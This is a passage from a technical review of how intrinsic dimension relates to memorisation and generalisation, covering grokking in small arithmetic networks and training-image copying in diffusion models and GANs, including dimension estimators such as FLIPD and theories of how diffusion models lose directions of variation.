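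Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, used a similar method on unseen sums. The average local dimension reached 20–25 while their transformers were memorising and settled near 5 once they had generalised.

In these experiments, the representations of both training sums and new ones have a higher dimension during the memorising phase than after it, the opposite of what the claim about memorised examples would predict. However, all three studies pooled examples with different answers, and none measured each answer's group separately. As with image classifiers, the dimension of each group could fall while that of the whole cloud rises.

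The change also matters more than the exact figures, which Ruppik and colleagues warn are not directly comparable between networks of different designs.

### A penalty on dimension

If a fall in dimension helps a network to generalise, forcing dimension down should make grokking happen sooner. Kazanskii (2026) tested this in *How to Tame Grokking*. He measured the participation ratio of the representations in each hidden layer, again pooling all answers. Most of his experiments used a feed-forward network, which passes activations from layer to layer without a transformer's attention step.

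In the ordinary run that Kazanskii plots, the participation ratio stays high for most of training, then collapses near the time of grokking. The deepest hidden layer changes most, and the early layers hardly change. He reports that the collapse came before grokking in every run.

How long the collapse in dimension precedes grokking depends on how both are defined. In his timing analysis, Kazanskii dated the collapse to the first step at which the participation ratio in the deepest layer fell below half its value before training. On average, this happened after about 19,000 steps, whereas grokking came after about 283,000. Such an early halving is weak evidence about what triggered grokking. His test for grokking also requires accuracy above 99.9% on unseen sums for ten evaluations in a row, so it marks the end of the rise in accuracy. A collapse could therefore come before grokking by this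 definition but after accuracy had begun to rise.

In the intervention, Kazanskii let the network train normally at first, then added a penalty to its loss equal to the total variance outside a chosen number of leading directions. For example, if the variances are 4, 1 and 1 and the chosen number is one, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The table gives the average number of steps to grokking with the best settings he found. The permutation task is to combine two reorderings of five objects.

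| Network and task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 |
| Feed-forward, division | 330,900 | 8,400 |
| Feed-forward, permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Transformer, permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 |

The averages for the feed-forward network without the penalty include a few runs that never grokked, which Kazanskii counted as taking the full 500,000 steps. The results also depend on the penalty strength. At the strength that worked best for addition, the feed-forward network took about 177,000 steps to learn permutations, and one or two runs in ten failed.

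The speed-up on addition is still very large, but lower dimension may not be the cause. Networks with a target of 64 directions kept a higher participation ratio than those with a target of 16, yet both grokked after about 7,000 steps. Targets of 2, 4 and 8 directions were slower, at 15,000 to 18,000 steps. If low dimension itself drove grokking, lower targets should speed it up more, at least until the network had too few directions to represent the solution.

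A network can also reduce the penalty without losing any dimensions. Halving every activation divides each variance by four, so the penalty in the example drops from 2 to 0.5, while the participation ratio remains 2. The method therefore also discourages large activations, and this may have a similar effect to weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, with no penalty on dimension, cut the average time to grokking on addition from 362,100 steps to 27,200.

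In wider transformers, whose vectors had 128 coordinates, all five runs grokked without the penalty but only one of five grokked with it. Kazanskii had kept the target at four directions, which worked for vectors of 32 coordinates, and suggests that wider models may need a different setting.

### The rank of the weights

In October 2026, Mehendale and Chopra published a study of the effective rank of weights, which is roughly the number of directions in which a table of weights acts strongly on its inputs. The rank of the representations is a different quantity, because a table can have high rank even if all its inputs lie along one line.

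Mehendale and Chopra trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and tracked the input weights of the feed-forward part. Every transformer memorised its training sums within 250 steps. Those that grokked reached 95% accuracy on unseen sums for the first time between steps 6,500 and 21,000, and they call this step the onset.

Weight decay lowered the effective rank whether or not a network later grokked. It multiplied the weights by 0.999 at every step, so by step 4,000 their random starting values had shrunk to 2% of their original size. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured the fall in the transformers' effective rank from step 4,000 onwards. They also trained feed-forward networks, some of them on random answers, and measured the first layer.

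| Network | Outcome | Fall in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Grokked (29 runs) | 60% |
| Transformer | Only memorised (7 runs) | 15–23% |
| Feed-forward | Grokked (15 runs) | 10.5% |
| Feed-forward, random answers | Mostly memorised (5 runs) | 1.1% |

Both comparisons link the larger fall to generalising, but the control groups are imperfect. Six of the seven transformers that only memorised had weaker weight decay than the ones that grokked. The seventh had the same weight decay, and its effective rank fell by 15%, so the evidence that weight decay doesn't explain the whole difference comes largely from one run. The networks trained on random answers reached 90% accuracy on their training sums and then fell to 84%, so they never memorised all of them.

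In the transformers, dimension typically began to fall when accuracy on unseen sums had reached about a third, and it fell fastest about 900 steps later. The feed-forward networks passed 95% accuracy before their effective rank began to fall, which happened about 6,400 steps later on average.

Changing the weight decay altered this late fall but had little effect on grokking. With no weight decay, the effective rank of the feed-forward networks fell by 15%, and grokking began at about step 12,700. With a weight decay of 0.1, it fell by only 0.5%, and grokking began at about step 13,400. Generalisation in these networks therefore didn't depend on a fall in the rank of the weights.

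Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank from the start. They replaced a table of weights with the product of two narrower tables. The product's rank can't exceed the dimension the two tables share. Writing the weights as a product changes the speed of learning even when the rank isn't limited, so the right comparison is with a product that has no rank limit. They trained five transformers for each limit.

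| Limit on rank | Input weights: runs that grokked | Input weights: average onset | Embedding: runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,400 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the input weights and 8 in the embedding, so most of these limits were high enough to allow it. They still made grokking less reliable and did not clearly speed it up. With five runs per limit and onsets that varied by thousands of steps, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but an effect as large as Kazanskii's would have been obvious.

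Some work on grokking uses "dimension" for other quantities. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) measures how far disturbances spread through the gradients, and this quantity rises from 0.90 to 1.20 on a task with no separate test examples. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) measures the path the attention weights follow during training, where a single direction accounts for 68–83% of the variance.

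### Whether the fall causes generalisation

The results of the two sets of interventions seem to conflict, but the interventions changed different things at different times. Kazanskii's penalty acted on representations and began after the network had had time to fit its training sums. The limits on rank acted on the weights from the first step. Timing mattered in Kazanskii's experiments, where starting the penalty at step 500 led to grokking after about 22,000 steps, compared with 7,000 when it started at step 2,000. A network may need spare dimensions while it is learning the rule, even if the rule it learns uses few of them.

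The timing suggests that dimension mostly falls as the network generalises or afterwards. Tang and colleagues tracked how clearly the representations formed a loop, as they should if the network has placed its numbers on circles. Accuracy on unseen sums changed about 1,000 steps before the loop measures in transformers, and at about the same time as them in feed-forward networks. When at least 20% of the training answers were wrong, the transformers failed to generalise within the training period, and the link between accuracy and the loop measures largely disappeared.

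Mehendale and Chopra give a more specific account of what the network loses. For each table of weights, they counted the directions needed to keep the transformer's outputs within 10% of their original values. The count was between 27 and 53 about 3,000 steps before the onset, and between 8 and 13 after the transition. It fell while the network was removing the parts that had stored individual answers. On this account, the circles form while the memorised answers still take up extra directions, and the dimension falls as those answers disappear.

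Weight decay could produce some of the correlation by encouraging both generalisation and the fall in dimension. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation (methods such as weight decay that restrain a network during training). *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found grokking only within a narrow range of weight decay. Weight decay can also lower dimension without improving generalisation. When Brown and colleagues made regularisation too strong in image classifiers, the dimension of the last layer kept falling while accuracy on new images got worse.

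Weight decay isn't always necessary for grokking, since Mehendale and Chopra's feed-forward networks grokked without it. Singh and colleagues also changed how quickly transformers grokked by moving the step that rescales their activations to a standard size. Across these designs and different training settings, networks generalised as their features became more compressible. The link between compact representations and generalisation on this task therefore doesn't depend on weight decay alone, but it is still a correlation.

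## Image generators: memorised pictures lie where the model has few directions of variation

Ross and colleagues found that image generators tend to have fewer directions of variation around memorised pictures than around others. They call their explanation the manifold memorisation hypothesis. In the arithmetic networks, by contrast, hidden representations had more dimensions while the network was memorising than after it had generalised. However, those dimensions were measured in the network's activations, whereas Ross and colleagues measured variation among the pictures that a generator can produce.

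### Noise and the score

Most of the experiments use diffusion models. In training, the network receives photographs with random noise added, from a faint trace to enough to hide the photograph completely, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Leaving aside a rescaling that many models apply, a noisy picture is a clean picture plus σ times random noise of variance 1. The network's estimate of the noise then gives the score:

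score = −(estimated noise) / σ

The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy pictures, so it points in the direction in which their density rises fastest. If a model has stored only one photograph, the score always points straight at that photograph.

### Two dimensions at the same picture

The hypothesis compares the local dimensions of the data manifold and the model manifold at the same picture. The first is roughly the number of ways real pictures of this kind vary, and the second is roughly the number of ways the generator can vary them.

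In overfitting-driven memorisation, the model's dimension is lower than the data's. If the model's dimension is zero, it can only produce an exact copy. If it is low but above zero, the model produces a partial copy, in which the colours may change, for example, but the layout can't. Unlike a distance threshold, comparing dimensions works the same way for partial and exact copies. *Losing dimensions* (2024) studies how a model gradually loses directions of variation as training data become scarce.

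In data-driven memorisation, both dimensions are small. The model has learned the data correctly, but the data themselves vary little, as when a prompt names one famous print.

Ross and colleagues illustrate both types with points on a flat sheet. The true data lie either on a circle, where the dimension is one, or exactly at its centre, where it is zero. They drew 100 training points, and one landed by chance on a sparse stretch of the circle. A diffusion model trained on these points overfitted the isolated one. It produced near-copies of that point, and its estimated dimension there was close to zero instead of one. The model also produced copies of the centre, but a dimension of zero is correct there.

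More training data or a better model design should reduce overfitting, but neither helps with data-driven memorisation, because the model already represents the data accurately. The developer has to change the data instead, for instance by removing duplicates. Comparing the model's fit to training and unseen pictures can't reveal data-driven memorisation.

The hypothesis assumes that the model fits well enough for the two manifolds to roughly coincide. If the model's pictures lie nowhere near the real ones, its dimension is irrelevant to memorisation. The definitions also set no threshold for how small a dimension must be to count as data-driven memorisation, and they count any model dimension below that of the data as overfitting, even 5 where the data have 6.

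Ross and colleagues prove that even a small shortfall in the model's local dimension, compared with the data's, eventually leads to copying, in the sense that the model produces pictures very close to the training picture far too often. The probability of landing within a small distance r of a picture shrinks roughly as r^d, where d is the local dimension, so it shrinks more slowly for the model than for the data. Suppose the dimension is 5 for the model and 6 for the data, and the two probabilities are equal at distance 1. At distance 0.001, the model is 1,000 times too likely to land that close, but only about one in 10^15 of its pictures within distance 1 would do so. The theorem guarantees copies if the model generates enough pictures, but with a shortfall of one dimension, that number may be far more than anyone will ever generate.

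### Duplicates and prompts

Two propositions connect the hypothesis to known causes of memorisation, and one of them concerns duplicates. If the data spread smoothly over a curve or surface, any single point has probability zero, so two independent draws never coincide. Exact duplicates can therefore occur only at a picture that has positive probability of its own, and such a picture is an isolated point of the data manifold, with dimension zero.

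The converse also holds if the dataset is large. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a particular picture, a dataset of 1,000 has a 26% chance of containing that picture at least twice, and a dataset of 10,000 has a 99.95% chance. By this argument, copying a duplicated picture is data-driven memorisation. Near-duplicates, such as different crops of one photograph, give a dimension that is low but not zero.

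The argument assumes that the training set consists of independent draws from the true data, so a poster's repetition across thousands of web pages is part of that data. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) rejects this and excludes duplicates from the data-driven category because they result from biased sampling. If the poster's true dimension is above zero, a model that can only copy it has overfitted. The type of memorisation a duplicate causes therefore depends on what counts as the true data.

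The other proposition is that a prompt can't raise the dimension. The pictures that fit "a red car in the rain" are a subset of all pictures, and a subset can't extend in more directions than the whole. A more specific prompt adds constraints and usually lowers the dimension. This can produce either type of memorisation, because the prompt may actually allow few possibilities, or it may match so few training pictures that the model overfits to them.

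### What a long guidance vector indicates

Text-to-image models compute the score twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

guided score = score without prompt + λ × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

Here λ is the guidance strength, and the difference in brackets is the guidance vector. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that a memorised prompt leads to the same picture whatever the starting noise, while the pictures from an ordinary prompt vary. They reasoned that a memorised prompt must steer the process unusually strongly, which should make the guidance vector long.

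They tested this on Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, with 500 memorised prompts and 2,000 others. They identified 76% of the memorised prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others by measuring the length of the guidance vector at only the first step of a single generation.

Ross and colleagues explain this result in terms of dimension. In a simplified case, the possible pictures lie on a flat d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. Noise of standard deviation σ pushes a picture off the surface in D − d directions. The score points back towards the surface, and its component in each of these directions has an average square of 1/σ². Its components along the surface are close to zero. The squared length of the score is therefore about (D − d)/σ², which is largest where the dimension d is lowest.

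Stable Diffusion works in a space of 16,384 coordinates. If, for example, the pictures near a given one vary in 1,000 directions without a prompt, an ordinary prompt might leave 900 of those directions, and a prompt that triggers a memorised picture would leave none.

| Squared length, in units of 1/σ² | Ordinary prompt | Memorised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score with prompt | 15,484 | 16,384 |
| Guidance vector | 100 | 1,000 |

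The score itself differs by only 6%, because most directions were already ruled out without the prompt. Those directions cancel in the guidance vector, which therefore differs tenfold. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the directions that the prompt removes count about 56 times as much in the squared length of the guided score, so their effect is visible there too. Consistent with this, Ross and colleagues found that the lengths of the guided score and the guidance vector increased together across 20 memorised and 20 other images.

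In this calculation, the length of the guidance vector measures how many directions the prompt removes, not how many are left. If a model reproduced a picture even without a prompt, the vector would be short even though the dimension was zero.

*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any direction is ruled out completely. For normal distributions with the same centre, each direction adds (1/v′ − 1/v)² × v′ to the average squared length of the guidance vector, where v is the variance without the prompt and v′ the variance with it. A prompt that halves a variance of 1 adds 0.5, while one that cuts it to 0.01 adds about 98. The vector's length therefore depends mainly on the directions in which the prompt removes almost all the variance.

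### Estimating a generator's dimension

Because neighbour-based estimates are unreliable in such high dimensions, Ross and colleagues used three methods that read the dimension from the generator itself.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues introduced the normal-bundle method in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022). They proved that when the noise is slight, the score points back to the manifold at right angles to it. So they add slight noise to a picture many times, compute the score for each noisy copy, and count the independent directions among the scores. These directions leave the manifold, so subtracting their number from the ambient dimension gives the manifold's dimension. For spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, the method estimated 11 and 51. For a tangled curve in the same space, it estimated 1, whereas a linear method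 estimated 98.

The method requires about four noisy copies per coordinate, or 65,536 for one picture in Stable Diffusion. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found that computing the scores alone would take two and a half hours per picture. They proposed another method, FLIPD, which takes about a fifth of a second.

FLIPD is based on how noise dilutes density. Noise gives a sheet in three-dimensional space a thickness proportional to σ, so halving σ doubles the density on the sheet. A line spreads out in two directions, so halving σ multiplies the density on it by four, and for a single point the factor is eight. In general, the density at a point on the manifold is proportional to σ^(d−D), and therefore

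d = D + slope of log-density against log σ.

An earlier method, LIDL, trained several models at different noise levels and fitted a line to find this slope. Kamkari and colleagues showed that the slope can be calculated from the score of a single diffusion model:

d ≈ D + σ² × (T + |score|²)

T is the sum, over all coordinates, of how fast each component of the score changes as the picture moves along that coordinate. The score is zero on the sheet. Moving a distance δ off the sheet changes it to −δ/σ², and moving along the sheet leaves it at zero, so T = −1/σ² and the estimate is 3 − 1 = 2. Calculating T exactly is slow when there are thousands of coordinates, so in practice FLIPD estimates it from how the score changes along one or more random directions.

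The third method is for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. It measures the local dimension of the outputs as the rank of the Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes when each random number changes slightly. The rank is the number of independent ways the picture can change. It is zero if no small change to the random numbers alters the picture.

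The normal-bundle method and FLIPD were designed to estimate the dimension of the data. Ross and colleagues reinterpret their results as estimates of the dimension of the model. The two dimensions are the same when the model is accurate. When it isn't, an unexpectedly low estimate may mean that the model has too few directions of variation, as the hypothesis requires, or that its score is inaccurate.

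### Whether the numbers are dimensions

FLIPD sometimes gives negative values for photographs, although a dimension can't be negative. Kamkari and colleagues found this with U-Nets, the convolutional networks that most image diffusion models use. Simpler networks gave plausible positive values even though their pictures looked worse. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that U-Nets remove fine-grained noise better than coarse noise, but they didn't test this.

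The estimate also depends on the noise level σ, because it doesn't count directions in which the data vary by less than σ. For a distribution with three very narrow directions, three moderate ones and four wide ones, FLIPD gave 7 at a low noise level and 4 at a higher one. In theory σ should be as small as possible, but learned scores become unstable at very low noise levels.

The original proof that FLIPD approaches the true dimension covered only flat manifolds. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) extended it to realistic manifolds in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*. The extended proof still describes what happens as the noise approaches zero, and *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) confirms that an error remains at any fixed noise level.

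That error can be very large when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, as is usual for images. Osada tested both diffusion methods on artificial data in 3,072 dimensions, the same number as a CIFAR-10 photograph. The table gives the average error.

| True dimension | Shape | Normal bundle | FLIPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Flat | 2,171 | 8 |
| 900 | Curved | 2,171 | 783 |
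| 10, 80 or 200 | Flat | 2,949 | 256 |
| 10, 80 or 200 | Curved | 2,986 | 1,241 |

Judging by its errors, the normal-bundle method returned nearly the full 3,072 dimensions every time. The cause may be the cut-off that separates real directions from negligible ones. When Kamkari and colleagues chose the cut-off differently, the method's average error on data in 800 dimensions fell from 572 to 12.

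Inaccurate values can still test the hypothesis, because it predicts only that memorised pictures rank below others. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests on mixtures of manifolds, FLIPD ranked the points perfectly by dimension even when its values were wrong. For real photographs, they compared FLIPD with the size of the compressed PNG file, a rough measure of complexity, and found rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.88 on four image datasets. The ranking is therefore meaningful, but a low rank may only mean that a picture is simple.

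### Exact and partial copies of small photographs

Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, the diffusion model iDDPM and the GAN StyleGAN2-ADA. They then took the pictures that most resembled training images, just under 600 from iDDPM and just under 500 from StyleGAN2-ADA, and looked through them by eye for exact and partial copies. They estimated the model's dimension with the normal-bundle method for iDDPM and from the rank of the Jacobian for StyleGAN2-ADA.

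In both models, memorised pictures generally had lower estimated dimensions than the others, though the groups overlapped. To find out which type of memorisation this was, the researchers also estimated the dimension of the data around the matching training images, using principal component analysis on each image's neighbours.

| | Model's dimension | Data's dimension | Suggested type |
|---|---|---|---|
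| Exact copies, both models | Low | Low | Data-driven |
| Partial copies, StyleGAN2-ADA | Low | Similar to images not memorised | Overfitting-driven |

The exact copies, which are the most obvious cases of memorisation, appear to have occurred where the data itself had few dimensions, so the clearest evidence of overfitting comes from the partial copies in the GAN.

The way Ross and colleagues estimated the dimension of the data somewhat favours this conclusion about exact copies. They normally used 100 neighbours, but used only the closest ones for images that had especially close neighbours. This helps to detect duplicates, whose dimension should be zero, but it also gives a low estimate to any image with a few near-copies, whatever the data around it are like.

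The GAN estimate counts a direction as real if it is stronger than the weakest 10% of all directions in all the pictures. On average, nine-tenths of the possible directions therefore count by construction, so the results can be used to compare pictures but not to give the dimension of any one of them. For iDDPM, the noise level was chosen after checking how well the estimates tracked memorisation in 1,000 generated pictures. Choosing it this way makes a difference between the groups easier to find, so that difference is weaker evidence than one found at a noise level fixed in advance.

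The GAN pictures with the lowest dimensions were simple ones, which were not necessarily memorised. Simple pictures are also easier to memorise, so the difference in dimension between memorised and other pictures could partly reflect a difference in complexity. To correct for this, Ross and colleagues divided each estimate by the size of the picture's compressed file. The lowest values then belonged to memorised pictures that weren't especially simple, such as certain cars, and the groups separated slightly better. Complexity, as measured by file size, therefore doesn't explain the whole difference.

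### Memorised images in Stable Diffusion

The largest test used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and real images instead of generated ones. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) had identified training images that the model reproduces. Ross and colleagues used the 86 that it copies exactly when given the image's own caption. They left out Webster's other categories, in which many captions lead to the same few images, so this experiment doesn't test partial copies. Webster's method didn't use dimension, so the test isn't circular.

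For comparison, they used 4,251 images that they treated as not memorised: 2,000 from a subset of the training data chosen for visual appeal, 2,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, and 251 drawings of monsters from the game Tuxemon. They computed FLIPD with and without the caption, as well as the length of the guidance vector.

All three measures separated the memorised images from most of the others in the expected direction. The guidance vector appeared to give the strongest signal, but it requires the caption. FLIPD also worked without one, so it could flag memorised images whose captions are unknown. Later detectors have built on this work, and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses local dimension as a baseline.

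Simplicity doesn't seem to explain this result. The Tuxemon drawings compress to smaller files than the memorised images, yet their estimated dimensions were consistently higher. But the groups came from different sources, so the memorised images could differ from the rest in some other way that lowers the estimate.

No method could estimate the dimension of the data at this scale, so the experiment can't show whether the memorisation was overfitting-driven or data-driven. It supports the claim that memorised images lie where the model has few directions of variation, but doesn't test the more specific claim that the model has fewer directions there than the data do.

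Stable Diffusion works on compressed versions of pictures. An encoder turns a picture's 786,432 pixel values into a code of 16,384 numbers, and a decoder turns the finished code back into a picture. Kamkari and colleagues argue that this preserves the dimension because the encoder and decoder nearly undo each other, but they leave this untested. Each code stands for a whole picture, so the measurements concern what the model can produce.

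The activations inside the denoising network could behave quite differently, as they did in the wide autoencoder that Zhang and colleagues studied. So low dimension in a generator's outputs doesn't contradict the high dimension that other researchers found in the hidden layers of networks that had memorised.

### Rewriting the prompt

If memorised pictures lie where the dimension is low, changing the prompt words that lower it should reduce copying. Wen and colleagues had already found a way to identify such words, by calculating how strongly each one affects the length of the guidance vector. Ross and colleagues instead calculated how strongly each word affects FLIPD, an estimate of the dimension. For several memorised film and podcast images, the words with the strongest effects in both calculations included "Netflix", "interview" and "podcast".

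They then randomly chose one to eight words or word fragments from each prompt, favouring those with the largest effect, and asked the language model GPT-4 to replace them while keeping the meaning. For example, "Talks on the Precepts and Buddhist Ethics" became "discussions about the precepts and Buddhist principles", and the image generator no longer produced the memorised image.

Changing more words made the pictures less like the training images, but it also made them fit the prompt less well. Choosing words by their effect gave a better balance between the two than choosing them at random. FLIPD estimates dimension more directly than the guidance vector, but it did about as well here. The experiment is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because rewriting a prompt changes more than the dimension.

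Ross and colleagues also tried raising the dimension directly by adjusting the numbers that represent the prompt to increase FLIPD. The pictures at first became more complex and less like the training images, but with further increases they filled with chaotic textures and stopped making sense. Such textures raise the estimated dimension without making the picture more realistic.

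## How diffusion models lose dimensions when training data are few

*Losing dimensions*, which first appeared in October 2024, proposes a theory of how a diffusion model goes from producing varied pictures to producing partial copies and then exact ones, losing its directions of variation one group at a time. Dimension again refers to the set of pictures a model can produce near a given one, but the theory tracks it at every noise level.

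### Why a perfect fit ends at the training images

Suppose a network sees noisy versions of N training images and has to guess the clean image behind each one. The best guess for a noisy picture x is a weighted average of the training images, in which image yᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(−|x − yᵢ|²/2σ²) and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The score that follows from this guess is called the empirical score:

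empirical score = (weighted average of training images − x) / σ²

For example, suppose the training images are the numbers 0 and 1, and x is 0.4. At σ = 1, the nearer image, 0, has 52% of the weight, and the average is 0.475. At σ = 0.3, its weight is 75%, and the average is 0.25. At σ = 0.1, its weight is more than 99.99%, so the score points almost exactly at 0.

As the noise approaches zero, a single image receives all the weight. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, conclude that a perfectly trained model memorises. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Generation exactly reverses the addition of noise, so it must recover the starting distribution, which contains only the training images.

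A network that learned the empirical score exactly would only reproduce its training pictures, however large the dataset, so networks that produce new pictures must not have learned it exactly. In *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support*, Chen and Slepčev (2026) trained a diffusion model on 40 points from a circle. When they ran the generating process down to a lower noise level, the samples moved closer to the circle but also clustered around the 40 points.

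### Counting free directions

The Jacobian of the score records how the score changes as the picture moves, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly the score pulls the picture back in each direction. If the data have a normal distribution with variance v in some direction, this pull, multiplied by σ² to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, is

pull = σ² / (v + σ²).

A picture can move freely where the pull is close to 0, and a pull of 1 cancels any movement. *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2024) used these eigenvalues to follow a model that has learned the true score, the score it would learn from unlimited data. The table shows the pull in three directions.

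| Noise variance σ² | Data variance 1 | Data variance 0.3 | Data variance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 |

At high noise the three directions are hard to tell apart. As the noise falls, the high-variance direction separates from the others first, and for a while each direction has its own level of pull. Ventura and colleagues call this the manifold coverage phase, because the pictures then spread out along each direction in the right proportions. At very low noise only two levels remain, and the number of directions with a pull close to 0 is the dimension of the manifold, here two.

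The last row is different for the empirical score. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) shows that once the noise is much smaller than the distances between training images, the score near image yᵢ is −(x − yᵢ)/σ² apart from a tiny correction. The pull is then 1 in every direction, so the dimension is zero. Any direction that becomes free as the noise falls must therefore stop being free before the noise reaches zero.

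### Why a high-variance direction can close first

As long as many training images share the weight, their peculiarities average out and the empirical score stays close to the true one. Memorisation begins when a few images have most of the weight. *Losing dimensions* uses a method from the physics of disordered materials to calculate when this happens.

Let S be the standard deviation of half the squared distance from x to each training image. The images that contribute most to the average are about S/σ² standard deviations closer to x than is typical. Among N images, the closest is usually about √(2 ln N) standard deviations closer. When S/σ² exceeds this, the dataset has no images at the required distance, and the closest few take over. The critical noise variance is therefore

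critical σ² = S / √(2 ln N).

The simplest case is a noisy picture that lies at distance √d from the centre of the data along a single direction, where d is the number of coordinates. If the data have variance v in that direction, S is about √(dv), and the condition becomes

critical σ² = √( dv / (2 ln N) ).

The critical noise is higher for larger v because the training images differ more in their distance from x, so the closest ones stand out sooner.

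The main example has 30 coordinates and 1,000 training points. The data have variance 1 in two directions, variance 0.3 in five and none in the rest. The critical noise variance is 1.47 for the two high-variance directions and 0.81 for the five lower-variance ones. In theory, the model therefore loses the two high-variance directions first as the noise falls. More data lowers these critical values only slowly, because the number of training points appears inside a logarithm. With a million points, they are still 1.04 and 0.57.

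This would explain how a model can copy a prominent feature before it copies a whole image. Suppose portraits vary most in background and less in expression. A model trained on too few portraits might then reproduce one portrait's background while still varying the expression.

These figures make the order look more certain than it is. The simple formula assumes that the noise variance is large compared with v, which isn't true at 1.47 or 0.81. The full condition replaces σ⁴ with (v + σ²)² and adds a small term that is the same for every direction. Solving it for this example gives a critical value just under 0.55 for both groups, so neither closes first. The predicted order returns when there are more coordinates for the same amount of data. With 300 coordinates and 1,000 points, the full condition gives about 3.7 and 2.3.

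The result also depends on where the noisy picture is. A distance of √30 is 5.5 standard deviations of the data in a high-variance direction, and few noisy pictures lie that far out. Nearer the centre, the direction matters much less. The researchers describe the step from this calculation to the eigenvalues as heuristic, and claim only that high-variance directions are lost first under some conditions.

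### What trained networks do

The theory describes the empirical score, which real networks don't learn exactly. The researchers therefore trained small networks on the same kind of artificial data, with seven free directions in 30 coordinates, and varied the number of examples.

With many examples, the networks kept all seven directions free even at a noise variance of 0.00001, where the empirical score would leave none free. With 250 or 500 examples, the eigenvalues dropped roughly where they would if only the five low-variance directions were still free. This matches the predicted order, although a count of five doesn't identify which directions are left. With still fewer examples, the prediction failed, and the two high-variance directions appeared to be the free ones. The researchers attribute this failure to their theory's assumption of a large dataset.

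They also trained image models on subsets of several datasets and estimated the dimension from the sharpest drop in the eigenvalues. For MNIST digits, the estimate rose steeply from about 400 training images and peaked at around 4,000. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it was still rising at the full size of the dataset, which they interpret as a sign that even the model trained on the full dataset had partly memorised its data.

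These results support the claim that models have fewer directions of variation when training data are scarce. They can't be used to test the order in which directions disappear, because nobody knows the true variances of photographs along the manifold. The drop in dimension was less clear for photographs than for digits. Finding it required different settings for each dataset, so the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates.

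*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) provides separate evidence that copying begins with common features. The researchers trained diffusion models on artificial data built from a hierarchy of parts, so they could recognise a copied part inside a new whole. Early in memorisation, the models produced common parts too often, and the same happened with images. The researchers tracked how often features appeared rather than measuring dimension, and a common feature isn't necessarily one that varies widely.

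### Learning the manifold before memorising

If the empirical score leads only to copies, a model must first learn something else to produce new pictures. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) argue in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* that it learns the shape of the manifold.

As the noise σ falls, the true score's pull towards the manifold grows in proportion to 1/σ², while the part that depends on how densely the data cover the manifold stays about the same size. A learned score with large errors can therefore still lead to the right manifold, even if it contains little information about where on the manifold the data are concentrated.

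Shen and colleagues prove that such a rough score can spread samples over the manifold more finely than the training data do. For N examples on a k-dimensional manifold, the training points leave gaps of about N^(−1/k). The model's samples reach every region down to a size of about N^(−β/(4k)), where β measures how smooth the manifold is, so they cover the manifold more finely only if β is greater than 4. With 100,000 examples, k = 10 and β = 8, the size is 0.32 for the training data and 0.10 for the model, ignoring constants and logarithms.

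The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The data lie exactly on one smooth, closed manifold whose dimension is known, with no region where they are extremely sparse or dense.
- The model learns the score accurately at high noise.
- At low noise, the score must be one that points to the nearest point of some smooth k-dimensional surface through the training data.

The last assumption matters most because, as Chen and Slepčev point out, it builds projection onto a surface into the scores the model may learn. A model restricted in this way can't collapse onto isolated points, because its surface must have k dimensions. The theorem therefore proves that a finite dataset contains enough information to find the manifold without memorising, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary network will do so or describe the course of training. In experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the score aligned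 with the direction to the manifold early in training and that copying increased later.

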